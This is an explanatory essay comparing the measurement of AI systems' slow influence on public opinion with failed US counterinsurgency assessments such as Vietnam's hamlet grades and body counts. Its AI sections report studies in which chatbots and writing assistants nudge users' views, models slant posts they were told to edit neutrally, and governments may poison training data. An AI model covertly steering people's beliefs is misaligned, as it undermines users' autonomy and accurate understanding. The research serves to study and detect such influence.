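# Measuring AI's slow influence on populations: lessons from failed assessments in counterinsurgency

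## What is being measured, and why compare it with war

Diffuse influence is change in beliefs, habits or institutions that is small for each person, slow, and spread over a whole population. Newspapers, radio and television have all had this kind of influence. AI systems that converse and write, such as ChatGPT, may have it too, but this is hard to measure. The US armed forces faced a similar problem in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, where they spent years trying to find out whether ordinary people were starting to support the side the US backed. Those efforts mostly failed, and military analysts have described the failures in detail.

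OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If a system used across most of a country moved opinion on some policy by half a percentage point a year, a net one person in two hundred would change sides each year, after perhaps a few hundred conversations about recipes, homework and occasionally politics. The shift would not be noticeable in any single conversation, but over ten years support could go from 48 to 53 percent. Much smaller shifts can matter. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, remarks in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (2026) that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election. About seven million people voted there in 2024, so that is roughly 0.3 percent of voters, far below what an ordinary opinion poll can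 detect.

### Channels and levels of influence

Conversation is the most obvious channel. In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) treat a chatbot's output as testimony, meaning information about the world that reaches the user through an apparently social partner. How far a statement moves someone depends on how much weight they give it relative to what they already believe. The paper suggests that users may give it more weight when the system remembers earlier sessions, keeps a steady persona and agrees readily. It calls the gradual result "epistemic drift", a cumulative shift in what feels true or plausible. This is a hypothesis based largely on clinical reports of extreme cases. Many persuasion studies would miss such drift. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) points out that most record only whether a person switched sides or took the AI's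 advice, so they count someone whose scepticism has merely weakened as unaffected.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) distinguishes three ways such influence could do harm. It could shift political support undemocratically, weaken people's contact with the truth, or reduce their autonomy to form their own views. These harms need different measurements. A survey of voting intentions might detect the political shift, but it would not show whether people's factual beliefs had become less accurate.

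AI also helps people write. Naaman's team asked participants to write short essays on questions such as the death penalty and gave some of them deliberately slanted autocomplete suggestions. Those participants ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, and Science News reports that even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. Ordinary models can slant text without being asked to. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models human-written posts on contested topics, with instructions to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. The models still shifted the posts' stance. A version of Google's Gemma moved posts towards the "in favour" side on every topic except atheism.

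People increasingly ask chatbots questions they once typed into a search engine. OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users when it reported that search use in ChatGPT had nearly tripled in a year. A chatbot usually composes one answer instead of listing competing links, so users see fewer alternatives to any slant in it. Chatbots can also influence users through companionship, which Morrin and colleagues say is many users' explicit reason for talking to them. They expect that attachment makes the system seem more reliable.

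AI also produces or annotates some political material. Some politicians have released chatbot versions of themselves. On the social network X, a feature called "Explain this post" uses the model Grok to add context to posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced the feature from its published code and ran it on posts about abortion. The context Grok produced agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice posts.

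All these channels reach individuals first, but the effects need not stay with them. In a group, people who never touch an AI system still deal with people who do, and an effect that reaches them this way is a spillover. Tsirtsis and colleagues give a mathematical model of how this could work. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). When someone with opinion x posts through an AI, readers see

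m·x + (1 − m)·ν

where ν is the position the AI treats as neutral and m, between 0 and 1, is the share of the original opinion that survives the edit. Each person then forms a new opinion, giving a weight λ to the view they started with and 1 − λ to the average of what they see from their neighbours. Then everyone posts again. Take some illustrative numbers: everyone starts at 0.5, λ is 0.2, m is 0.9 and ν is 0.7. The first edit moves a post from 0.50 to 0.52, which hardly anyone would notice. But the edited posts shift their readers, whose own posts get the same treatment, and the group settles at about 0.56. The final shift is nearly three times the size of the first edit. The AI acts like an extra neighbour who talks to everybody and never changes position.

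There is much less evidence about real groups than this arithmetic might suggest. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) reports 50,000 simulated group discussions, with language models playing the humans. A neutral AI had more effect in groups of similar people than in mixed ones. The researchers offer their results as hypotheses and acknowledge that many of their theoretical assumptions come from research on individuals.

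Institutions can also change, even if no individual's opinion does. If the staff of a welfare office all draft their letters with the same model, the office's tone and its reasons for refusal may come to follow the model's habits. Morrin and colleagues raise a darker possibility, that chatbots become the first point of contact in immigration, welfare or criminal justice and shape how people understand their rights. This is a forecast, and they report no cases of it.

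### Counterinsurgency and "hearts and minds"

An insurgency is an armed movement that fights a government while depending on the people around it for recruits, supplies and information, or at least for their silence. Counterinsurgency is the military, political and economic effort to defeat one. *On "Other War"* (2006) reviews decades of work on the subject by the research institute RAND. The dominant theory of the early 1960s held that rapid economic change had unsettled traditional societies faster than new governments could respond, and that insurgents won support by promising an alternative. Its remedy was to protect people, raise living standards, widen political rights and curb corruption. Sir Gerald Templer, the British general who ran the campaign in Malaya in the early 1950s, called this approach winning "hearts and minds". In Vietnam the more formal term was pacification.

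Some at RAND doubted that governments needed to win hearts and minds. The economist Charles Wolf argued in 1965 that insurgents need supplies at a reasonable cost, which they can get through payment or coercion without being liked. On this view, a government should focus on what people do and need not care much about how they feel. His colleagues Albert Wohlstetter and Daniel Ellsberg objected that repression changes how people feel, and that insurgents need less payment or coercion to get help from villagers who resent the government.

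This was partly a dispute about what to measure, and the end of the Vietnam War is relevant to it. By the early 1970s the South Vietnamese government was offering many villagers better terms than the insurgents could. When North Vietnam invaded in 1975, the state collapsed. RAND's review attributes the collapse to a lack of legitimacy, though it notes that other scholars blame the loss of American support. If the review is right, villagers behaved for years as if they supported the government but felt little loyalty to it. Usage figures for AI might mislead in a similar way, because a person who consults a chatbot every day may believe little of what it says, while an occasional user may have adopted its view on something important.

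*Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014) traces how American forces judged their progress in the three wars. Assessment is the regular judgement of whether a campaign is achieving its aim.

| War | Course | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Full-scale US combat from 1965; last US ground troops left in 1972; South Vietnam fell in 1975 | Enemy dead were the main measure from 1966 to 1968; from 1967 the Hamlet Evaluation System also graded hamlets every month |
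| Iraq | US-led invasion in March 2003; insurgency followed; US forces withdrew at the end of 2011 | Assessment centred on counterinsurgency from about 2006 to 2009 |
| Afghanistan | US operations began in October 2001; the Taliban retook power in August 2021 | The NATO-led headquarters set up a formal process in 2009, and three commanders in a row then changed it |

### Activity, effect and four terms

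Military planners distinguish measures of performance, which record whether a force completed its tasks, from measures of effectiveness, which record whether those tasks brought the objective closer. In *Learning from the Struggle to Assess Counterinsurgency and Stabilization Operations in Afghanistan*, White (2017) counts money spent, projects completed and troops trained as measures of performance. Measures of effectiveness include whether local people choose to support the insurgency and whether the new troops can and will fight. American officials knew the difference, and in 2010 the US ambassador in Kabul told civilian staff to emphasise effects over inputs and outputs. But White found the problem still far from solved in 2012, and puts much of the blame on institutional problems: an unclear mission, several chains of command and constant staff turnover.

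The same distinction applies to AI. A company can measure what share of users saw a notice that its chatbot makes mistakes, and that share might reach 100 percent. But when Naaman's team tried a similar notice, people remained strikingly susceptible to the AI's slanted suggestions, according to Science News.

Four more terms are necessary for judging any measurement of this sort.

An *indicator* is something observable that people record because they think it reflects what they want to know. For example, the number of roadside bombs in a district is an indicator of its security. White notes that this number can mislead if the insurgents have left for their own reasons or if patrols have moved to places without militants.

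*Reliability* is the degree to which different observers or repeated measurements agree. American units in Vietnam had different rules for counting enemy dead, and some included civilians, so two units could have reported different totals for the same fight.

*Validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. A perfectly accurate count of enemy dead would be reliable, but it would not measure any change in villagers' trust in their government.

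The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the influence. Nobody can observe it, so analysts look for a substitute. Mushen and Schroden describe how NATO analysts in Bosnia, after the 1995 peace agreement, judged how normal an area was by comparing it with a "control" town that had largely escaped the violence. This method is weak because the town may have escaped for reasons that already made it unusual.

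### How far the comparison goes

Applying lessons from these wars to AI is a risky inference. Wohlstetter wrote of the disasters of Vietnam that "the worst may be the 'lessons' that we'll draw from it", though he went on to draw some carefully himself. RAND's review suggests asking how far a case is an example of something general, and how its features differ from those of earlier cases. AI monitoring and counterinsurgency assessment are both attempts to detect slow change in a population's attitudes. The wartime evidence can therefore help us understand the problems of measurement, but it isn't evidence of whether AI's effects exist or how large they are.

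In both cases the target is a belief, which nobody can observe. Asking people whether their beliefs were influenced does not solve this, because they may not have noticed. In Naaman's study, roughly three quarters of the participants who wrote with a slanted assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

The change is also slow, and the methods for tracking it are often replaced. In Afghanistan, new commanders introduced new methods in 2009, 2010 and 2011, which made it hard to keep a consistent series of measurements. With AI, the source of influence changes too. Morrin and colleagues observe that companies can alter most of the relevant settings centrally and spread the change quickly. A five-year trend in opinion would therefore reflect many different systems under one brand name.

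A clean baseline is also missing. The Afghanistan headquarters had no formal assessment process when Schroden visited in October 2008, seven years into the war, and no later effort could fully recover the missing data. CTV News reported that OpenAI passed one billion active users less than four years after it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Anyone who starts measuring now will be studying a population that has already had a great deal of exposure, meaning contact with AI systems or their output.

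Finally, the assessor often has a stake in the answer. Mushen and Schroden write that some commanders chose metrics and shaped assessments to fit the message they wanted to send to Washington and the public. AI companies hold the best data on their users and earn money from those users' attention. OpenAI's advertising trial reached annualized revenue of more than $100 million in under six weeks. This gives outsiders a reason to want their own access to the data, though it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI has distorted a finding.

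The differences are at least as important. The US government wanted Vietnamese villagers to support Saigon, so its analysts knew which direction counted as success. AI firms mostly have no single persuasive aim, so an observer may not know which shift in opinion to look for. A model's stated opinions are a poor guide, since the models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested spoke favourably of atheism but tended to shift posts against it when editing them. There are exceptions, and one of the clearest is Grok's tilt on abortion, which the same researchers traced to a specific guideline that X had given the model.

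AI users also do not live under armed threat. A villager who told an interviewer the wrong thing could be in danger from either side. Someone answering a questionnaire about chatbots has far less to fear, so surveys should be more trustworthy than they were in wartime, though people may still adjust their answers out of embarrassment.

Digital records are far richer than anything an army collected, and they are created automatically through use, whereas soldiers had to fill in forms. But the war in Iraq gives some reason for caution. The military's central database there filled up with duplicate, incorrect and incomplete entries. Mushen and Schroden add that analysts had endless data but no framework for using it, and often calculated a metric just because they could.

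The last difference is the absence of an enemy. Insurgents adapted to whatever their opponents did, and they could attack a village because it had become friendly to the government. AI companies compete for customers, which is a much milder contest. Some hostile activity may exist, since Grisold and Schneider mention suspicions that governments "groom" language models by manipulating their training data. The absence of an enemy mostly makes measurement easier, but it also makes the results harder to check. The fall of Saigon in 1975 and of Kabul in 2021 gave analysts an outcome against which to check years of reports. Slow change in opinion may never produce such a clear outcome, so a mistaken assessment of AI's influence could stand for a long time.

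## Ratings by officials: the hamlet scores of South Vietnam

In January 1967 the United States began asking its advisers in South Vietnam to grade the country's hamlets, the small settlements where most rural people lived. Every month each adviser reported how secure and how well governed the hamlets in his district were. The grades, collected in the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES), became the main official evidence on whether pacification was working, and analysts still disagree about how useful they were. That same year the Army hired outside researchers to interview villagers and compare their accounts with the advisers' grades, which gives analysts unusual evidence on the question.

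### How a hamlet got its grade

American officials already had reason to distrust local figures. *The American Experience with Pacification in Vietnam* (Cooper, Corson and colleagues, 1972) describes how Washington relied until late 1963 on reports from Vietnamese province and district chiefs. After a coup that November, the CIA's director, John McCone, learned that the chiefs had felt obliged to "create statistics" that would please their own government. American advisers played a larger part in the reporting from 1964, but the maps could still be misleading. Government troops would spend a few weeks in a district of Quang Nam province, insurgent attacks would fall, and officials would mark the district as safer, but attacks soared again after the troops left.

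In October 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked the CIA for something better. Its staff drafted a form with 191 yes-or-no questions for each hamlet. American agencies in Saigon agreed that this would overwhelm the advisers, and within weeks the planners replaced it with a shorter multiple-choice worksheet.

The senior American adviser in each district, usually an army officer, filled in the worksheet. A district had about 50 hamlets on average, and some had more than 100. The adviser gave each hamlet 18 letter grades, three for each of six factors. Half the factors concerned security: enemy military activity, enemy political activity and subversion, and the strength of friendly forces. The other half concerned development: local administration and politics; health, education and welfare; and the economy.

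Grades ran from A (best) to E (worst), and the worksheet described each grade in words. For military incidents, an E meant armed insurgents in the hamlet at night and sometimes by day. A C meant activity in neighbouring hamlets and occasional sniping on the roads. An A meant a month without an incident in the hamlet, near it or on the routes to it. The adviser also answered 14 questions about problems that month, such as misconduct by friendly troops. Hamlets under enemy control got the label "VC" (Viet Cong) instead of grades.

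Staff at province headquarters reviewed the worksheets and sent them on to Saigon. A computer there turned the letters into numbers, from 1 for E to 5 for A, and took a plain average of the 18. A hamlet with an average between 3.5 and 4.5, for instance, was rated B. Officials then combined the hamlet scores into a single national score.

### The 1968 reliability study

By June 1967 the US command thought the system was ready for an outside test. An Army evaluation unit gave the work to the Simulmatics Corporation, a research company led on this project by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool. In *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) state that they tested reliability, not validity. Nobody had an independent standard of how pacified a hamlet was, so they could only check whether different observers agreed.

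Fieldwork began in August 1967. American teams, each with a Special Forces officer and a civilian, interviewed advisers in 40 districts and promised them anonymity. In 28 of these districts, students from Saigon University interviewed 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets. The two groups coordinated only in Saigon, so that residents would not connect them.

The villagers answered questions about their lives, and the research team read each interview and graded the hamlet by the HES's own criteria. The villagers' answers were enough to grade 16 of the worksheet's 35 topics, and the officials' answers were enough for 23. This produced one rating based on the villagers' answers and another based on the hamlet chiefs' answers. The team's analysts then made a third rating, always choosing a grade between the limits that the interviews had set. Because this rating drew on the same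 interviews, it was not really independent of the other two.

The researchers compared each rating with the adviser's. A correlation of 1 would mean that two ratings rose and fell exactly together, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they had no linear relation.

| Subject of the rating | Villagers and HES | Hamlet chiefs and HES | Analysts and HES |
|---|---|---|---|
| All indicators together | .07 | .35 | .23 |
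| Security factors | too little information | .53 | .53 |
| Development factors | too little information | .30 | .14 |
| Enemy military incidents | .384 | .509 | .535 |
| Education | .269 | .302 | .389 |
| Share of refugees in the hamlet | .163 | .534 | .427 |
| Government response to popular aspirations | .053 | .274 | .116 |
| Government management | .000 | .277 | .197 |
| Government information activities | −.031 | .235 | .054 |
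| Misconduct by friendly forces | −.061 | −.072 | −.017 |

Overall, what villagers said about a hamlet would have been almost no help in guessing the adviser's grade. This is partly because, as Pool and colleagues point out, both ratings contained random error, which lowers a correlation. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two ratings' reliabilities. If only half the variation in each rating reflected real differences between hamlets, the .07 would become .14, which is still very low. The sample also contained just one A hamlet and none at the bottom of the scale, and correlations tend to shrink when the cases are similar.

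The individual items are more useful than the totals. Villagers and advisers agreed most about whether there had been fighting. They agreed fairly well about schools, which the researchers suggest is because anyone can count pupils and classrooms. Their accounts of whether the government responded to what people wanted were almost unrelated, although this item was close to the whole purpose of pacification. There was no agreement at all about misconduct by friendly troops, perhaps because villagers kept quiet about it to one questioner or another.

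Some of the disagreement came from the worksheet itself. Of the 40 advisers, 28 had difficulty translating what they saw into its terms for the six factors. Some gave hamlets an E for medical care because no mobile medical team had visited, even though a good government clinic was five kilometres away. The detailed guidelines allowed a higher grade in such cases, but these advisers had relied on the worksheet alone. Others remarked that many parts of the United States could not easily earn an A for development. Several noted that the worksheet had no place to record popular loyalty to the government, which is a problem of validity that more agreement between raters would not have fixed.

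### "Basically sound", but optimistic

Pool and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the HES was "basically sound" for reporting on the country as a whole and down to the district level. Their main reason is that most hamlet averages fell within one letter grade of the independent ratings. When the raters were villagers, 68.9 percent did.

Chance could account for nearly all of this agreement. Advisers gave more than four fifths of the sampled hamlets a B or a C, so two people giving grades from a similar range would often land within a grade of each other. The researchers calculated from how often each kind of rater used each score that chance alone would have produced 66.8 percent agreement with the villagers. The actual agreement was about two percentage points higher.

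When the two grades differed widely, the adviser's was also usually the higher one. It was more than a full letter above the villagers' grade in 29.2 percent of hamlets (roughly 31) and more than a full letter below in 1.9 percent (roughly two). Compared with the other sources, the advisers were substantially more optimistic about development but no more optimistic, and perhaps slightly more pessimistic, about security.

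The researchers nevertheless wrote that advisers were "not inflating their ratings". They mainly meant that grades did not rise over an adviser's tour, and that officers did not raise them to please their superiors. Most month-to-month changes were small. Province staff all denied judging an adviser by the progress of his hamlets. Only one adviser in 40 said he had considered how his superior would react to his grades, and two reported pressure from a Vietnamese district chief, which they had resisted. These are officers' own accounts of their honesty, but the anonymity gives them some weight.

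An adviser who is honest in this sense can still rate hamlets too high from the start and continue to do so. Optimism bias is a systematic lean towards favourable findings, whether or not anyone intends it, and the comparison with the villagers fits that description. The researchers argue that a steady bias does not distort trends, because it cancels out when one month's score is subtracted from another's. This is correct if the bias is steady, but their own figures raise doubt about that. By the analysts' estimate, one of 11 advisers in their first three months gave average grades more than a letter too high, compared with four of 13 who had served more than seven months. These numbers are too small to establish whether the bias changes with time served.

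They also concede that downward movement might have gone unreported, which could create a false upward trend. In a group of 100 hamlets, ten might improve by one grade each year while ten decline by one grade. If advisers reported every improvement but only half the declines, the records would show a net gain of five grades a year, or 25 after five years, even though every reported improvement was real and the average grade had not changed.

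### Which advisers agreed, and with whom

The researchers also looked for the conditions under which an adviser's average for his district came within one letter of the analysts' rating.

| Adviser's situation | Districts within one letter grade |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 40 hamlets to rate | 9 of 10 |
| 40 to 79 hamlets | 9 of 13 |
| 80 or more hamlets | 2 of 5 |
| Some Vietnamese language training | 14 of 16 |
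| No language training | 6 of 12 |
| Civilian adviser also in the district | 9 of 9 |
| No civilian adviser | 11 of 19 |

All these patterns are plausible, but they come from the same 28 districts, and a district with a civilian adviser may also have had fewer hamlets or an officer who spoke Vietnamese. Pool and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small to separate such causes. One result also points the other way, since three of the seven advisers who used the widest range of sources graded well above the analysts, compared with one of the six who used the narrowest. The researchers took this as a sign that an optimistic adviser might sometimes know more than the villagers did, and recommended five or six intensive case studies of individual hamlets to find out who was right.

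Nine in ten advisers cited their own knowledge of the district as a source of information, three quarters named the Vietnamese district chief, and nearly half named village and hamlet chiefs. Other sources included intelligence officers, interpreters, government employees, militia units and defectors. Ordinary residents were not listed as a separate source, although advisers no doubt met some on their visits. More than half the advisers had no language training and would have depended on interpreters.

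This changes how to interpret the stronger correlation with hamlet chiefs' answers. If the adviser had spoken to the chief, or to a district chief who relied on him, the student interviewers may have collected the same story again. The agreement would then show that officials talked to each other. Alternatively, the chiefs may have known more than the average villager, particularly about enemy agents and taxation. The study's results fit both explanations.

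The interviewers never worked in hamlets graded E or labelled VC, because it was too dangerous. So none of the comparisons tested the system where a mistake about who controlled the population would have been largest.

### Did advisers make the grades up?

Ben Connable, a RAND analyst and retired Marine intelligence officer, is much harsher. In his chapter of *Innovation in Operations Assessment*, edited by Williams, Bexfield and colleagues for NATO, he argues that the HES encouraged "wilful and widespread data fabrication".

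He first argues that advisers had too little time to rate hamlets as instructed. An adviser was supposed to visit each hamlet every month when possible and consult two Vietnamese sources and two American or allied ones. If travelling there, talking to four people and completing the worksheet took one day, 30 hamlets would take the whole month, without a day off, and most districts had more than 30. The adviser also had to run an operations centre, support Vietnamese troops in combat and keep his own compound from being overrun. A handbook for district advisers in Quang Nam listed duties of this kind and did not mention the HES.

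Connable writes that advisers were reluctant to lower a grade because it might lead their superiors to investigate. For a hamlet that nobody had seen, the safe course was to repeat last month's grade or raise it a little. If enough advisers did so, the national score would gradually rise. It did rise, and by 1972 the HES rated more than 90 percent of the countryside as pacified. Yet advisers reported that the Viet Cong quietly controlled many top-rated hamlets, and that spending a night in some of them could be deadly.

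Connable admits that no one can prove widespread fabrication empirically. Fabrication could explain the steady rise in the score, but so could a real improvement in security. Stories about particular A-rated hamlets show that some grades were badly wrong, but not how many, or whether the adviser had lied.

In the 1968 study, 16 of 39 advisers said that they visited at least 80 percent of their hamlets each month, which suggests that a visit often took much less than a day. Thirteen visited fewer than 60 percent, and only one of the six advisers with 80 or more hamlets reached 80 percent. Connable is therefore right that many hamlets were graded without a visit that month, but his assumption that each visit took a day makes the task look harder than it was.

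Advisers spent an average of 12.3 hours a month compiling their information, rating the hamlets and doing the clerical work, with a range from 45 minutes to 40 hours. For a district of 50 hamlets, the average comes to just under 15 minutes per hamlet. In that time, an officer who knew a hamlet could update last month's worksheet but could hardly have thought through 18 grades afresh.

Advisers' security grades correlated at .53 with what hamlet chiefs told a separate team of students, which would be unlikely if the advisers had invented the grades wholesale. The correlation for development was weak enough that many of those grades could have been guesses, though confusion about the instructions would also have weakened it. Most likely, the security grades in 1967 were tolerable, and many development grades were guessed, based on misunderstood instructions, or carried over from the month before.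 The Simulmatics interviews do not show whether this was still true in 1972, after five years in which the score had become far more important to everyone above the adviser.

### What later scholars have done with the data

Political scientists have judged the HES more favourably than military analysts have. Connable quotes Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher as saying that no other systematic local record of a civil war covers so large a territory over so long a period. In *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, Kalyvas and Kocher (2009) used it to study the killing of civilians. They found that insurgents killed selectively where they were dominant but not in full control, while government and American forces used indiscriminate violence mainly in the areas that the insurgents dominated most. Both kinds of violence were less common in the most contested areas.

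Existing theories of civil war had predicted much of this, and random grades would not have reproduced it, so the finding is evidence that the data contain real information. It does not prove that the grades were accurate. An adviser who thought of a hamlet as enemy territory might have reported more violence there for that reason, and shared errors of this kind can also create a pattern.

Kalyvas and Kocher also warn against treating violent events as a simple measure of conflict. Advisers and villagers agreed best on the indicator for incidents, where a hamlet earned an A if it had none that month. But a hamlet can be quiet because the insurgents have no need to fight there. Advisers and villagers could therefore agree, correctly, that there had been no shooting, while the grade still gave the wrong idea of who controlled the hamlet.

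The scholars' use of the data is easier to defend than the generals'. A researcher who compares thousands of hamlets at the same date loses little if every adviser is half a grade too generous, and random errors partly average out. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) likewise relied on local records from several dates to study how bombing affected control. The American command wanted to know whether the whole country was moving in the right direction, and a bias that grows slightly each year makes the scores useless for that purpose.

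### Tet and the later versions

The field interviews took place before the Tet offensive of early 1968, when communist forces attacked cities and towns across South Vietnam. Cooper and colleagues note that pacification had shown little concern with cities until then. Even perfectly accurate hamlet grades would not have revealed whether the insurgents intended to attack the cities, so the offensive is better evidence of what the system left out than of errors in particular grades.

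Connable contrasts the grades with a written report from the advisers in Phong Dinh province for February 1968. The advisers described serious threats to the American effort, suggested local remedies, and could say openly what they did not know. He finds such reports more honest and more useful than the numbers. This is plausible, but he does not compare the report with the HES grades for the same province and month. The advisers were also writing after the attacks, which was easier than foreseeing them.

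By the middle of 1968, officials had begun to question the HES from within. Colonel Erwin Brigham, who had helped to devise it, published a list of its faults in 1970. The system depended on the subjective judgement of more than 250 advisers, whose standards might differ, and it ignored large areas of thinly populated land because it graded only hamlets. A new version, HES-70, took over in January 1970 after the two systems had run side by side for six months. The overlap was good practice because it let analysts see how much of a change in the scores came from the new method.

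Under HES-70, advisers stopped assigning letter grades and instead answered narrower questions of fact, such as what kinds of enemy attack had occurred. A computer in Saigon scored the answers. Advisers were not supposed to know how an answer affected the score, which made it hard to choose answers to produce a desired result. A 1971 glossary defined "regularly" as more than half the time, or at least three times a week on average, and "sporadically" as one to three times a month.

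These were sensible ways to make the ratings more reliable, but Cooper and colleagues saw drawbacks. An adviser who did not know why a hamlet had scored badly could not easily fix the problem, and an experienced adviser had nowhere to record what the questions missed. Cooper and colleagues recommended keeping the fixed questions but adding independent intelligence and free-form reports by well-qualified observers. The revisions also did not establish that the right questions were on the form. Two advisers could now agree on how often an official visited a hamlet without knowing what the residents thought of him.

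For a time the Americans checked the grades in the field. Robert Komer, who directed the pacification programme in 1967 and 1968, had a small staff of investigators reporting to him. They sent teams of Vietnamese into selected districts to answer the HES questions again, or to survey residents' attitudes and compare them with the grades. After Komer left, this work became more routine. The embassy's separate corps of provincial reporters had shrunk to one junior officer by 1971. Meanwhile, the computer system had grown into a large operation that produced many kinds of report.

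### Official ratings of AI's influence

Officials may well supply much of the early evidence on AI's diffuse influence, because they are easy to ask. A ministry that wants to know how AI is changing its welfare offices can ask the managers to grade those offices. A company can ask its own policy staff, or another AI model, to grade a sample of conversations for signs of undue influence. The Vietnamese record gives good reason to test such ratings before relying on them, though it doesn't prove that they would fail.

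The test should include the people the ratings describe. In the welfare example, the ministry would put matching questions to a random sample of claimants and compare their answers with the managers' one item at a time. Managers and claimants might agree closely on how long a decision takes but hardly at all on whether anyone had considered the claimant's circumstances, and an overall figure would hide that difference. The ministry should also publish how much agreement chance would produce, since 69 percent agreement means little when random grading yields 67 percent.

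The sample needs to include people who are hard to reach, such as claimants who gave up after dealing with a chatbot. They resemble the hamlets that the interviewers could not enter, because any harm AI has done may well be concentrated among them, and they are the first to drop out of a convenient survey.

Agreement between a company, its auditor and a regulator is weaker evidence than it appears if all three started from the company's own figures. The advisers in Vietnam agreed with hamlet chiefs at .35 and with villagers at .07, so anyone who checked only with the chiefs would have thought considerably better of the system.

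## Activity counts and how they are gamed

Advisers who graded hamlets had to judge how villagers were living, but much of the data the American command in Vietnam collected consisted of simpler counts of what its own forces had done. In his report to Washington for September 1967, General William Westmoreland listed 33,970 South Vietnamese troops airlifted around one region. Other reports listed the bars of soap that soldiers had handed out. Ben Connable, in his chapter of the volume edited by Williams and colleagues, traces this habit to the lack of a clear aim. Without one, officers could not tell how close they were to winning, so they reported how much they had done.

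### Why armies counted the dead

Counting had worked well in the Second World War. Analysts could estimate how far the loss of a ball-bearing factory or an oil refinery would set back German production, and production mattered because the Allies wanted to destroy Germany's ability to fight. From 1951, after China had entered the Korean War and the front had stopped moving, the American aim was instead to bring the enemy to the negotiating table. Senior officials began to treat enemy dead as evidence of progress towards that aim.

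In Vietnam the United States was not trying to capture territory, and nobody could observe a villager's loyalty. When the political scientist Douglas Kinnard surveyed generals who had served there, they complained mainly that Washington had never given them clear strategic guidance. The command fell back on attrition, expecting North Vietnam to give up once it was losing soldiers faster than it could replace them.

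Under that theory, a body count is useful only when compared with the number of replacements. Suppose an army of 200,000 loses 8,000 soldiers a month and recruits 9,000. Its opponent could accurately report 8,000 enemy dead every month for a year while the army grew by 12,000. Connable makes a similar objection to Westmoreland's reports, which gave casualties without a reliable total for the number of Viet Cong.

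### How the body count went wrong

Captured ground had little lasting value, so killing often became the only objective for battalion and even division commanders. They also needed a good ratio of enemy to American dead. Counting bodies in jungle and swamp was often impossible, and some units lost men on missions to try. Many officers stopped risking their soldiers to get a count and made up the number instead.

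Some units counted any dead Vietnamese as enemy. Philip Caputo, who led a Marine platoon, recalled the rule of thumb: "If it's dead and Vietnamese, it's VC." In a 1970 Army study, junior officers said they had received quotas and orders to recount until they had enough bodies. In Kinnard's survey, 61 percent of the generals thought units often inflated the count.

It is still unclear how much the body count was inflated. The Pentagon's total for 1965 to 1974 was 950,765 enemy dead. Its officials believed the true figure was about 30 percent lower, or roughly 660,000. Vietnam's government later reported about 849,000 military dead for 1955 to 1975, a third of them from causes other than combat, and at least 300,000 more soldiers are missing. The American total was either roughly right or far too high, depending on how the missing are counted. Even a correct total could contain large offsetting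 errors, if units included civilians and left out soldiers whose comrades had carried them away.

A second count can expose such errors. During Operation Speedy Express, American forces reported more than 10,000 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, at least 13 bodies per weapon. Guerrillas did retrieve weapons from the battlefield, so the ratio alone is weak evidence. But an Army inspector general estimated that the operation caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties, which suggests that many of the reported enemy dead were civilians.

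The count also gave units under pressure to produce bodies a reason to shoot at a man who ran away and little reason to find out whether he was a farmer. The number of deaths this caused is hard to estimate, since fear of ambush and permissive rules of fire also encouraged such shootings. Still, each such killing raised the count and gave a village a new reason to hate the government. Connable adds that false reporting damaged the Army too, because thousands of junior leaders lied and openly despised the superiors who made them do it.

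### Two thousand metrics in Afghanistan

The war in Afghanistan produced far more numbers. At one point a single regional command required its units to report more than 400 categories of metrics, and a senior assessment officer in Kabul estimated that units across the theatre faced over 2,000 mandatory metrics in 2011. In War on the Rocks' *Are We Winning Yet?*, Mark Stout of Johns Hopkins University mentions a colleague who in 2009 was offered a drive with 47 terabytes of "metrics" data on the war.

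White interviewed staff in Kandahar who could not keep up with requests for data. Field personnel rushed their answers, left some requests unanswered, and in many cases made up results to "satisfy the beast". Even at five minutes each, 400 figures would take one person 33 hours. People this overloaded have a reason to invent plausible numbers even if they don't want high ones, because it is the quickest way to finish the form. Some officials admitted in large, open NATO meetings that they had falsified data, though Connable thinks fabrication was probably less common than in Vietnam.

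The effort seems to have achieved very little. RAND researchers interviewed about 300 NATO officials who produced or received assessments of the campaign, and not one called the process useful or relevant to decisions. The interviews ended in early 2012, and the headquarters later made changes that Connable mostly approves of. The same chapter defends counting for narrower problems, such as finding submarines or countering roadside bombs, where analysts knew what outcome they wanted and could observe it.

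### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This covers several failures that need different remedies, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. In each, someone has a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and so favours whatever scores well on M.

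*Chasing noise* (regressional Goodhart) happens whenever the proxy is imperfect. In the simplest model M = G + error, so a very high M usually reflects both a high G and a lucky error. If both are normally distributed around zero, the best estimate of G is

M × var(G) / (var(G) + var(error))

When half the variation in scores is error, a unit that scores 10 points above average is probably only about 5 points better than average. A general who promoted the officers with the highest body counts would have promoted some of them for luck or careless counting. If a developer runs 20 versions of a model through a short bias test and releases the top scorer, that version will usually do worse on a second test.

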